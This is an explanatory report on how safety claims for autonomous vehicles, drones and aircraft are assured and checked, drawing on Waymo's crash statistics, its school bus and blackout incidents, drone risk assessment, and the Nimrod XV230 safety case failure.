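Inspectors can check some conditions that software depends on. They can look for dirty, loose or cracked sensors and read the fault codes stored by the truck's diagnostics. They could also confirm which software version is installed by comparing a digital fingerprint of its files with that of the version the developer tested. This check would reveal updates made after testing, such as the one the delivery company made to its robots after the braking test. CVSA's list of database fields has an entry for the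 odometer but no separate one for the software version. Adding one would take little work and would let an officer or investigator link every trip to the right test report.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the truck's software is the tested version, which could still have a dangerous weakness. Inspectors have to examine every truck's brakes because one truck's brakes reveal little about another's. Identical copies of a program, however, contain the same faults, so engineers who find a fault in one copy have found it in all of them. They have to find it through tests and analysis of what the program does. Until they do, every truck in the fleet can have the same defect and still pass a zero-defect inspection.

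CVSA's working group recognised this limit. It concluded, among other things, that federal standards for the driving performance of automated systems are needed. NHTSA has since begun work on such requirements, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The federal agency for trucking companies is separately developing proposed rules on the operation, inspection, repair and maintenance of automated trucks. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, points out that the national strategy of September 2026, which contains these plans, changes no regulation by itself. For now, an officer who lets a driverless truck bypass a weigh station has good evidence about its tyres but has to trust that it drives safely.

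### Drones: how much checking for how much risk

Drone operators in Europe have a rule that sets how independent a check should be for a given danger, which Waymo and the trucking companies lacked. The rule is part of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. EU authorities accept SORA when operators apply to fly drones in ways that the simplest rules do not allow.

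The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting other aircraft. The ground rating depends on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Together, the two ratings give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. The higher the level, the more the operator must do to meet a list of operational safety objectives, covering areas such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design.

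SORA separates two questions that safety cases often mix together. Integrity is how much safety a measure provides. Assurance is how well the operator has shown that the measure is really in place. There are three levels of assurance:

- Low: the operator declares that it meets the objective.
- Medium: the operator supplies supporting evidence, such as test results, analyses or records of experience.
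- High: a competent third party validates that the operator meets it.

The lower of the two ratings determines how much credit the operator gets. SORA calls the combined rating robustness. A company with an excellent maintenance programme but no evidence beyond its own statement has low robustness. So does a company with a weak programme, however well it is documented.

One of the objectives requires the crew to inspect the drone before a flight, to make sure that it is fit to fly and matches the configuration that the authority approved. This claim stays the same at every level of risk, and only the assurance changes. Suppose a company flies a drone up to three metres across, at no more than 35 metres per second, at low altitude in uncontrolled airspace, and takes no credit for extra safeguards such as a parachute.

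| | Over remote farmland | Over villages | Over a suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 500 | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| SAIL | II | IV | V |
| Assurance for this objective | Low | Medium | High |
| Inspection procedure | In writing, taking account of the designer's recommendations | The same, with checklists | The same, and a third party validates it |
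| Crew training | The operator declares that the crew has had it, and keeps the evidence | A written syllabus with theoretical and practical training | A third party validates the syllabus and verifies the crew's competence |

For flights over farmland, the authority receives little more than a declaration from the operator. This is weak evidence, but a crash there is unlikely to hit anyone, and a small operator could not afford an outside assessor for every flight. The law also requires the operator to have evidence supporting the declaration, and the authority can ask for it later.

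For drone flights over the villages, the company has to produce the checklist and the syllabus. An official who reads them can find a missing item, such as a check that the software version matches the approved one, but can't tell whether the crew follows the checklist when it's cold and a customer is waiting.

For drone flights over the suburb, a third party has examined the inspection procedure and the people who carry it out. The third party may be the authority itself or an organisation it accepts. Driverless trucks have a similar arrangement, in which CVSA writes the procedure and examines the inspectors. In both cases the company's own staff inspect the machine on the day, and the outside check makes it more likely that they know what to look for.

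The weak point is the risk rating, because the operator prepares it and everything else depends on it. In this example, an estimate of 490 people per square kilometre gives ground risk class 5, and one of 510 gives class 6. With the lower estimate, the company avoids third-party validation for this objective and several others, so an authority should independently check the population figure before any other number.

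## Waymo's operating record as evidence

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to the company's regularly updated safety page. Such a record is the most direct evidence about safety on real streets, because it doesn't rely on an argument that a test resembles traffic. But it is weaker evidence when the harm in question is very rare, or when the company has since replaced the software that drove most of the miles.

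### How many miles without a death

Suppose nobody has ever died in a crash involving a fleet's cars. If deaths occur independently and at a constant average rate λ per mile, the chance of driving d miles without one is e^(−λd). A dangerous fleet could therefore have a clean record by luck. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, the fleet must drive so far that a fleet with rate λ would have only a 1 − C chance of being that lucky:

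e^(−λd) = 1 − C, so d = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, the distance a fleet must drive without a death is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the death rate it is being compared with. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

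The formula also works with hours. Showing that a fleet meets the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take about 30 million hours without a death, or some 500 days for 3,000 vehicles that each run 20 hours a day. Deaths increase the distance required, from 275 million miles with none to 435 million with one and 578 million with two.

### Adding earlier evidence

A developer usually has test results, simulations and analyses before the first driverless mile. The formula doesn't use this evidence, but Bayesian inference can. The assessor assigns a starting probability to every possible death rate and revises these probabilities as the miles accumulate. Few assessors could defend a complete set of starting probabilities, though, and choosing favourable ones can decide the result.

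In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest final confidence that any starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs could give. Suppose an assessor has read the safety case and is 90% confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable starting point puts that 90% exactly at a tenth of the human rate. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad fleet has the best chance of a clean record. After d miles without a death, the odds that the fleet is no worse than human drivers are:

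odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^((h − t)d)

Here h is the human death rate and t is a tenth of it. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, after the fleet has driven 76 million miles, instead of the 275 million required by the simple formula. An assessor who starts with only 50% confidence needs 300 million miles. The lower mileage is therefore justified only if the safety analyses, tests and audits support the 90% starting confidence.

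The method protects against optimism only if the data are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily, much as SMIRK could miss a pedestrian or brake for no reason. A low-fidelity log records that the monitor failed but not which of these errors it made.

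Leaving the type of failure out of the log makes no difference while there are no failures. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know it calculates that roughly a thousandth as many are needed, so the less detailed log leads to a more optimistic conclusion.

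The evidence may have made one type of failure look almost impossible. If that type then occurs, the earlier belief was probably wrong, and a sceptic should lose a great deal of confidence. If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, the calculation cannot take this into account. Salako and Muhammad therefore repeat the calculation for every possible division of the failures between the two types and use the lowest result. Their figures are illustrative, and they have not converted decisions into miles or crashes. For operators, the practical lesson is to record how each failure happened while someone can still find out.

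### What Waymo's figures compare

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires from operators of automated vehicles. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It then compares its crash count with the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

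| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. Waymo's charts show 95% intervals, but the intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact. This simplification is reasonable for chance variation because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. However, the intervals do not include errors in Waymo's adjustments to the benchmark.

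The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. Following an NHTSA estimate, it also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

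The correction for unreported injuries raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction. The count of three serious-injury crashes could be too low, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. If there were nine such crashes, the reduction would still be 84%.

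Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by crash type. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The corresponding figures are 2 and 72 for single-vehicle injury crashes, and 88 and 169 for front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Compared with whom, and where

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it is a weaker achievement than matching a competent and careful driver, the level the new UN rules require. Waymo replies that it is asking how the number of crashes changes when its cars replace the driving people do now. It also points out that calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone would require good data on their mileage, which nobody has.

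*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covers 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. Better vehicles therefore explain little of the difference, though the newest-car group may still include drunk drivers.

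The choice of area can greatly change the human benchmark. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculate that human drivers in San Francisco are involved in 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high.

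Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference between the two benchmarks. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues use the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark is in principle more relevant to claims about those streets, but it depends more on the company's modelling. Waymo does publish the mileage and crash counts by small area needed to repeat the calculation.

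Waymo's advantage in San Francisco shrinks with the wider benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. In Austin its crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had driven very little there.

### Missing reports and empty cars

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo had to report almost any contact until NHTSA raised the threshold in June 2025. A raw comparison would be unfair to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues read the narratives of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies instead of correcting the human figures. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

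The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68%, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%.

This method's weakness is that the operators write the narratives. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of reports and compared its answers with the forms' tick-box fields. Among crashes with an injury, the model classified 7.5% as not worth reporting because the narrative never mentioned the injury. For airbag deployments, the share was 17.9%. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting every recorded deployment, but they may have missed some injuries. But they would have had to miss two out of every three reportable crashes to erase the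 whole difference from human drivers.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved empty cars. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo's best reply is that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

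Airbag deployment is also a better measure of severity than towing, because fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did, even though the other party had usually hit the automated vehicle.

### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It counts them with serious injuries and plans to compare them separately later.

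The simple formula's figure of 275 million miles overstates how far a fleet must drive before that is possible, because a fatal collision between two cars counts once in the national death rate but would appear in the record of a fleet that operated either car. The right comparison is the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such vehicles with human drivers over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet needs only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

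Average drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The difference would already be significant at the usual 95% level if Waymo's cars had been involved in no more than one, but not if they had been involved in two. This estimate is rough because human traffic is spread across the cities differently from Waymo's. It suggests that a statistically useful comparison of deaths will soon be possible, but one or two crashes could reverse the result, including crashes in which another driver ran into a stopped robotaxi.

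In the meantime, Waymo offers other evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

### Which studies are independent

| Study | Who did the work | What came from Waymo | Main result |
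|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety page | Waymo | Mileage, crash reports, method and analysis | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance study | Swiss Re with Waymo | Mileage and part of the analysis | 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | Mileage and crash reports | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Jang | A researcher who states no affiliation | Crash reports, along with those of other operators | A different mix of crash types |

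The IIHS study is the strongest independent evidence, though Waymo's page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of safety research partners. The study still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American operators must report crashes but not miles, and that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. A modest error in the mileage would change the result little. If Waymo had overstated its distance by a tenth, the 68% figure would fall to 65%.

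Jang compares the types of crashes rather than their frequency, so the analysis needs no mileage data. It cannot show that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, but it can help check where any advantage lies. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of crashes in driverless operation than among human drivers. This fits Waymo's own figures for intersections and single-vehicle crashes.

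In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. So the evidence does not suggest that the automated cars cause more of these crashes by braking abruptly, which is one possible explanation for the imbalance. However, it is too limited to show that they are hit less often than human drivers.

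None of this evidence applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the Waymo cars they studied and add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

### The school buses

Crash figures also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for such a bus. NHTSA learned of it from a media report and opened an investigation in October, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

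Waymo identified a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then continue, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This fault contradicts the claim that the car remains stationary until the bus has finished loading. Because the car has already detected the bus, it needs a better rule for when it may go, or better tracking of whether the lights are still flashing, rather than better detection of the bus.

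Most of the evidence of the violations came from outside Waymo. Cameras on the buses in Austin, Texas, recorded them, and the school district sent NHTSA a list of 19. Five of these happened after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that it had updated its software. The installation ran from 5 to 17 November, so some of those five cars may not yet have had the new software. That cannot explain the violations after the installation was complete, of which The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district citing one of them, on 1 December, as a sign that the changes had not solved the problem.

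Waymo nevertheless said in early December that it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. On 10 December it notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The repair was the November update, which was already in the cars and which new incidents had already called into question. NTSB, the federal accident investigator, opened its own investigation and lists further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

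So a second claim, that the update had corrected the fault, also failed. The evidence needed to support it can be calculated with the formula used for miles without a death. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in a thousand, the fleet has to meet 3,000 stopped buses without a violation. If Waymo's cars met 100 each school day (an assumed figure), that would take six school weeks. The company could have gathered some of this evidence sooner by replaying the recorded cases in simulation with the new software.

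Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, which would have removed most of the risk while the evidence accumulated. Waymo declined. Withdrawing the cars would have left some passengers with less safe drivers if Waymo's cars were better than humans around buses, but that claim is in dispute. Judging it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met as well as how many they passed.

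### The power failure of 20 December 2025

An outage on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send a remote assistant a request for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which had asked about cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections.

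For the first few hours the cars managed without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff retrieved the remaining cars manually. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The company knows of two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves.

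The failed claim was that remote assistants answer quickly enough to keep a waiting car from becoming an obstruction. It holds when requests arrive independently, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars request help at once. In an invented example, 400 cars each need an answer after every five minutes of driving, and the assistants can give 40 answers a minute. Each car then gets one answer every ten minutes and spends half its time stopped. Average response times on ordinary days are therefore poor evidence for this claim. TÜV SÜD's audit could also have found the remote assistance programme sound without testing such a surge.

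Waymo's staff could see the warning sign, a growing number of requests, and the public could see the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there have more context and send fewer requests. Marking the region addresses the cause of the surge, while the alert only gives staff more time to respond. That time would still have been useful that evening, when nearly an hour passed between the first excess of requests and the suspension.

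Crash statistics would not have revealed either problem. The commission receives data on stoppages, but Waymo at first claimed that the figures from that day were confidential. It later released them voluntarily, while reserving the right to keep its regular reports secret.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 calls for developers to find such failures systematically with safety performance indicators. As Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, an indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and the developer has to find out why. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average waiting time for a ride, doesn't call a safety claim into question in this way.

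For the school buses, an indicator might look like this:

- Claim: The car stays stopped for a school bus until the red lights go off.
- Measurement: The share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the car moves off too early.
- Threshold: One in 1,000.

Suppose the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses in a month and moves off too early at six of them. A fleet exactly at the threshold would average two violations a month, and would reach six or more by chance in only about 2% of months. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to be the cause, so the company should treat the claim as false until it has an answer. For a claim about children's safety, the company might sensibly investigate after the first violation and use the threshold to decide when to withdraw the cars.

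This is a lagging indicator, because it counts failures that have already happened. A leading indicator gives earlier warning. For the buses, it could be how often the software has low confidence about whether a stop arm is out. Waymo's new alert for dark-signal requests is a leading indicator for the claim about remote assistance, since the requests increase before the cars start obstructing traffic.

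An indicator also needs data that does not depend on the software it monitors. If the car does not detect that a bus's lights are flashing, it will drive on and record no violation. The cameras on Austin's buses did not rely on the car's software, so they could record violations that the car missed. A company without such cameras can have people or slower, more accurate software review a sample of recordings.

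Herd and Heinemann give the example of a detector that finds traffic cones at roadworks, run in a simulator where the ground truth is always available. In each image, the monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector missed and records a violation if that share exceeds a threshold. In pre-deployment tests, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. If the safety case simply added new results to that count, another miss would lower the figure by only 0.04 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice that the detector had started to fail.

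They therefore use a rule that raises confidence slowly while there are no violations and cuts it immediately when one occurs. They acknowledge that this departs from standard Bayesian updating. The drawback is that a single unlucky stretch can undermine a sound claim, which is probably acceptable if it leads to an investigation but less so if it automatically grounds a fleet.

### When an update makes old miles poor evidence

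Waymo's comparison pools data from all the software versions that have driven its cars without a human driver. Waymo gives three reasons for this: dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes for reliable statistics, recent miles make up most of the total, and researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study emergency braking.

The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's process for testing and releasing software has so far produced cars that crash less than average drivers. It is weaker evidence about the current version. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. If the latest month's software had doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction in those crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

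If Waymo replaced its software every month (an assumed interval), each version would drive far enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, who would have had about 63 over the same distance. To make the same comparison for serious injuries, a version would need to drive 14 million miles without one. For fatal crashes, it would need to drive 136 million miles without one. That would take eight months, and Waymo would have replaced its software seven times by then. Any claim about deaths would therefore have to rely on older versions.

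Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. They count further training of a classifier, or a change to its decision threshold, as significant. Correcting the speed limit for one street on a map would hardly matter for the rest of the city, but retraining a pedestrian detector makes the miles driven before it poor evidence for any claim about pedestrians, because a network that improves on average can still get worse at detecting people in work clothes.

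Between these cases, whether the earlier record still counts depends on the claim it is meant to support. After the school-bus update, earlier encounters with buses were little evidence of how the cars would now behave around them. Waymo's record of rear-end crashes could still count if tests showed that the update had not changed ordinary braking. The same reasoning applies to new surroundings. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall, so it provides little evidence about freeways or winter driving in Minneapolis.

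Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference so that evidence from an old software version can count toward a new one, if the assessor can justify a stated level of confidence that the new version is no worse. An operator can also limit exposure while gathering new evidence by releasing the update to a small part of the fleet first. A tenth of Waymo's cars would drive about 1.7 million miles in a month. Over that distance, software with Waymo's usual injury rate would have about one injury crash, compared with about six for software no better than an average human driver. A serious deterioration would therefore probably show up before the update reached the rest of the fleet.

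## How gaps in the evidence are found and handled

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It then exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case listed the hazard that probably killed them, but the manufacturer had not finished assessing that hazard.

The fullest account is *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, who spent two years on it. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* notes that the review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers. Haddon-Cave worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff, but still named the people he held responsible.

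Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and entered a bay containing a very hot air duct. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the overflow valve and the duct were both working as designed so, as in the Cruise accident, nothing need have broken. Enemy presence cut short the investigation of the crash scene and most of the wreckage later disappeared, though photographs and crucial recording equipment survived. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The findings about the safety case come from documents and witnesses, so they do not depend on the wreckage.

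### The hazards that stayed open

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, an MOD project team carried out the third, and the defence technology firm QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" in the work it delivered to the customer. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the reports contained only a vague recommendation of further work.

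At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ had sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully, then rated the outstanding risks itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

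The adviser would not have needed to read much to find the problem. If 40% of the entries in a long list are open, a reader who picks five at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one open entry. Picking ten raises the chance above 99%.

Other gaps were harder to spot because the safety case contained a false statement where evidence should have been. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD created after the review, lists several:

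| Statement in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
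| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year (an assumed figure), a rate of one leak per million hours would mean one leak a century. Even if the rate applied separately to each of 300 couplings (also an assumed figure), there would be only three leaks a year. Any maintenance engineer could have corrected the rate, but the safety case was prepared without involving the engineers at the Nimrod's home base, where few people knew it existed.

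Haddon-Cave traces these failures to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeats his recommendations in full. He says the MOD should keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that writers start from the risks instead of assuming the aircraft is safe. The armed forces or their regulator should write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft type should have one risk case and one risk register, both short and easy to understand.

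According to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses "safety case".

Bringing the work in-house would have given it to people who knew that the duct was hot throughout the flight. But a regulator that writes a risk case cannot judge it independently, so the arrangement works better if the operator writes the case and the regulator challenges it.

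### Deficits and defeaters

In 2011, Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon introduced the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a claim. An open hazard is one example. Every safety case has deficits by this definition, so its writers have to decide which ones matter and explain why they can tolerate the rest.

A defeater is more specific than a deficit. It is a particular reason why part of the argument might be wrong, and it can attack three things:

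- The claim. For "the duct cannot ignite fuel during flight", a defeater is that crews use the duct throughout the flight. Philosophers call this a rebutting defeater.
- The inference. "The Nimrod has flown for 30 years, so it is safe" has the defeater that the permanent refuelling equipment dates only from about 1989, so earlier flights reveal little about it. This is an undercutting defeater.
- The evidence. The leak rate of one in a million hours has the defeater that maintenance records show far more leaks. This is an undermining defeater.

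Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in templates for autonomous systems written for the MOD's research laboratory, use only the first two terms and count doubts about evidence as undercutting. The three-way division is more practical because each kind of defeater needs a different response. For example, a company can repeat a test that produced bad evidence, but repeating it will not fix a bad inference.

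### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, a method built around defeaters. Its premise is that confidence in a claim should grow as people eliminate reasons to doubt it, not simply as they collect results that agree with it. For example, claim 2.1 about the delivery robot is that it stops within one metre from 6 km/h. A hundred more braking tests on dry ground would add little confidence in that claim, but one test on wet leaves could refute it.

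For that claim, the method would go as follows:

1. State the claim, and write down every reason why it might be false: wet leaves reduce grip, the brakes wear, the software reacts too slowly.
2. For each reason, find evidence that would rule it out, such as a braking test on wet leaves.
3. Attack that evidence. The speed sensor may have been badly calibrated.
4. Attack the inference. The test robot may have had newer tyres than the fleet.
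5. Continue until each doubt has an answer that nobody can reasonably challenge, or record it as a residual doubt.

The result is a count, so a company that has eliminated four out of five doubts has a confidence of "4 out of 5", written 4|5. This is not a probability of 80%, because the remaining doubt may be the most important one. The count also depends on how finely the company divides its doubts. It could turn 4|5 into 5|6 by splitting one eliminated doubt into two, without learning anything new.

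*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published arguments, including one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The five that report residual doubts separately contain 648 defeaters in total, of which 100 (15%) remained as residual doubts. The share ranges from 8% for the collider to 31% for a medical ventilator. Leaving gaps is therefore normal even in careful work, but readers of these arguments can see how many remain, which the Nimrod's customer could not.

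### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby included defeaters in a broader method called Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars and describe five permitted kinds of argument step. Each step may need a side claim stating why the step is justified. Suppose the delivery company wants to claim that its robot is safe around pedestrians after dark.

1. Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "Safe around pedestrians" becomes "stops before touching a pedestrian in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters". The side claim is that this rate is good enough.
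2. Decomposition divides the claim into dry nights and rainy nights. The side claim is that these cover every night on which the robot will work. A reviewer who reads it may ask about fog.
3. Substitution replaces a claim about the fleet with one about the test robot. The side claim is that they have the same hardware and software.
4. Calculation derives a result, such as a stopping distance from speed and grip. The side claim is that the formula applies.
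5. Evidence incorporation connects a document to the claim it supports. The side claim is that the document is trustworthy and relevant.

The writers of the safety case then look for defeaters and either record each one with its answer or openly accept it as a residual risk. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares this record to the hazard log, the list of hazards that safety engineers already maintain. The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the decision.

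That standard is demanding, and authors can only judge it against information they can imagine. The side claims are probably more useful in practice. With them, the Nimrod safety case would have had to state that 30 years of flying covered the aircraft's current equipment and use, and somebody might have disagreed.

### How reviewers find what is missing

A simple traceability check can find some gaps. An engineer or a script follows the links between hazards, claims and documents, and lists hazards without a claim, claims without evidence, test reports for an old software version, and open actions without an owner or a date. Tracing back from the evidence can also reveal test reports that support no claim, which are either unnecessary or a sign that a claim is missing.

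These checks need a complete record. MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log* advises teams to keep the log for the system's whole life, to review it regularly, and to mark hazards as closed but never delete them. A later reader can then find out who closed a hazard and why.

A script can confirm that a link exists, but not that the linked document supports the claim. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a common example, which the Military Aviation Authority repeats. A safety case cites the hazard log as evidence that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated. The link is in place and the diagram looks complete, but a reader who opens the log may find that 40% of the entries are open.

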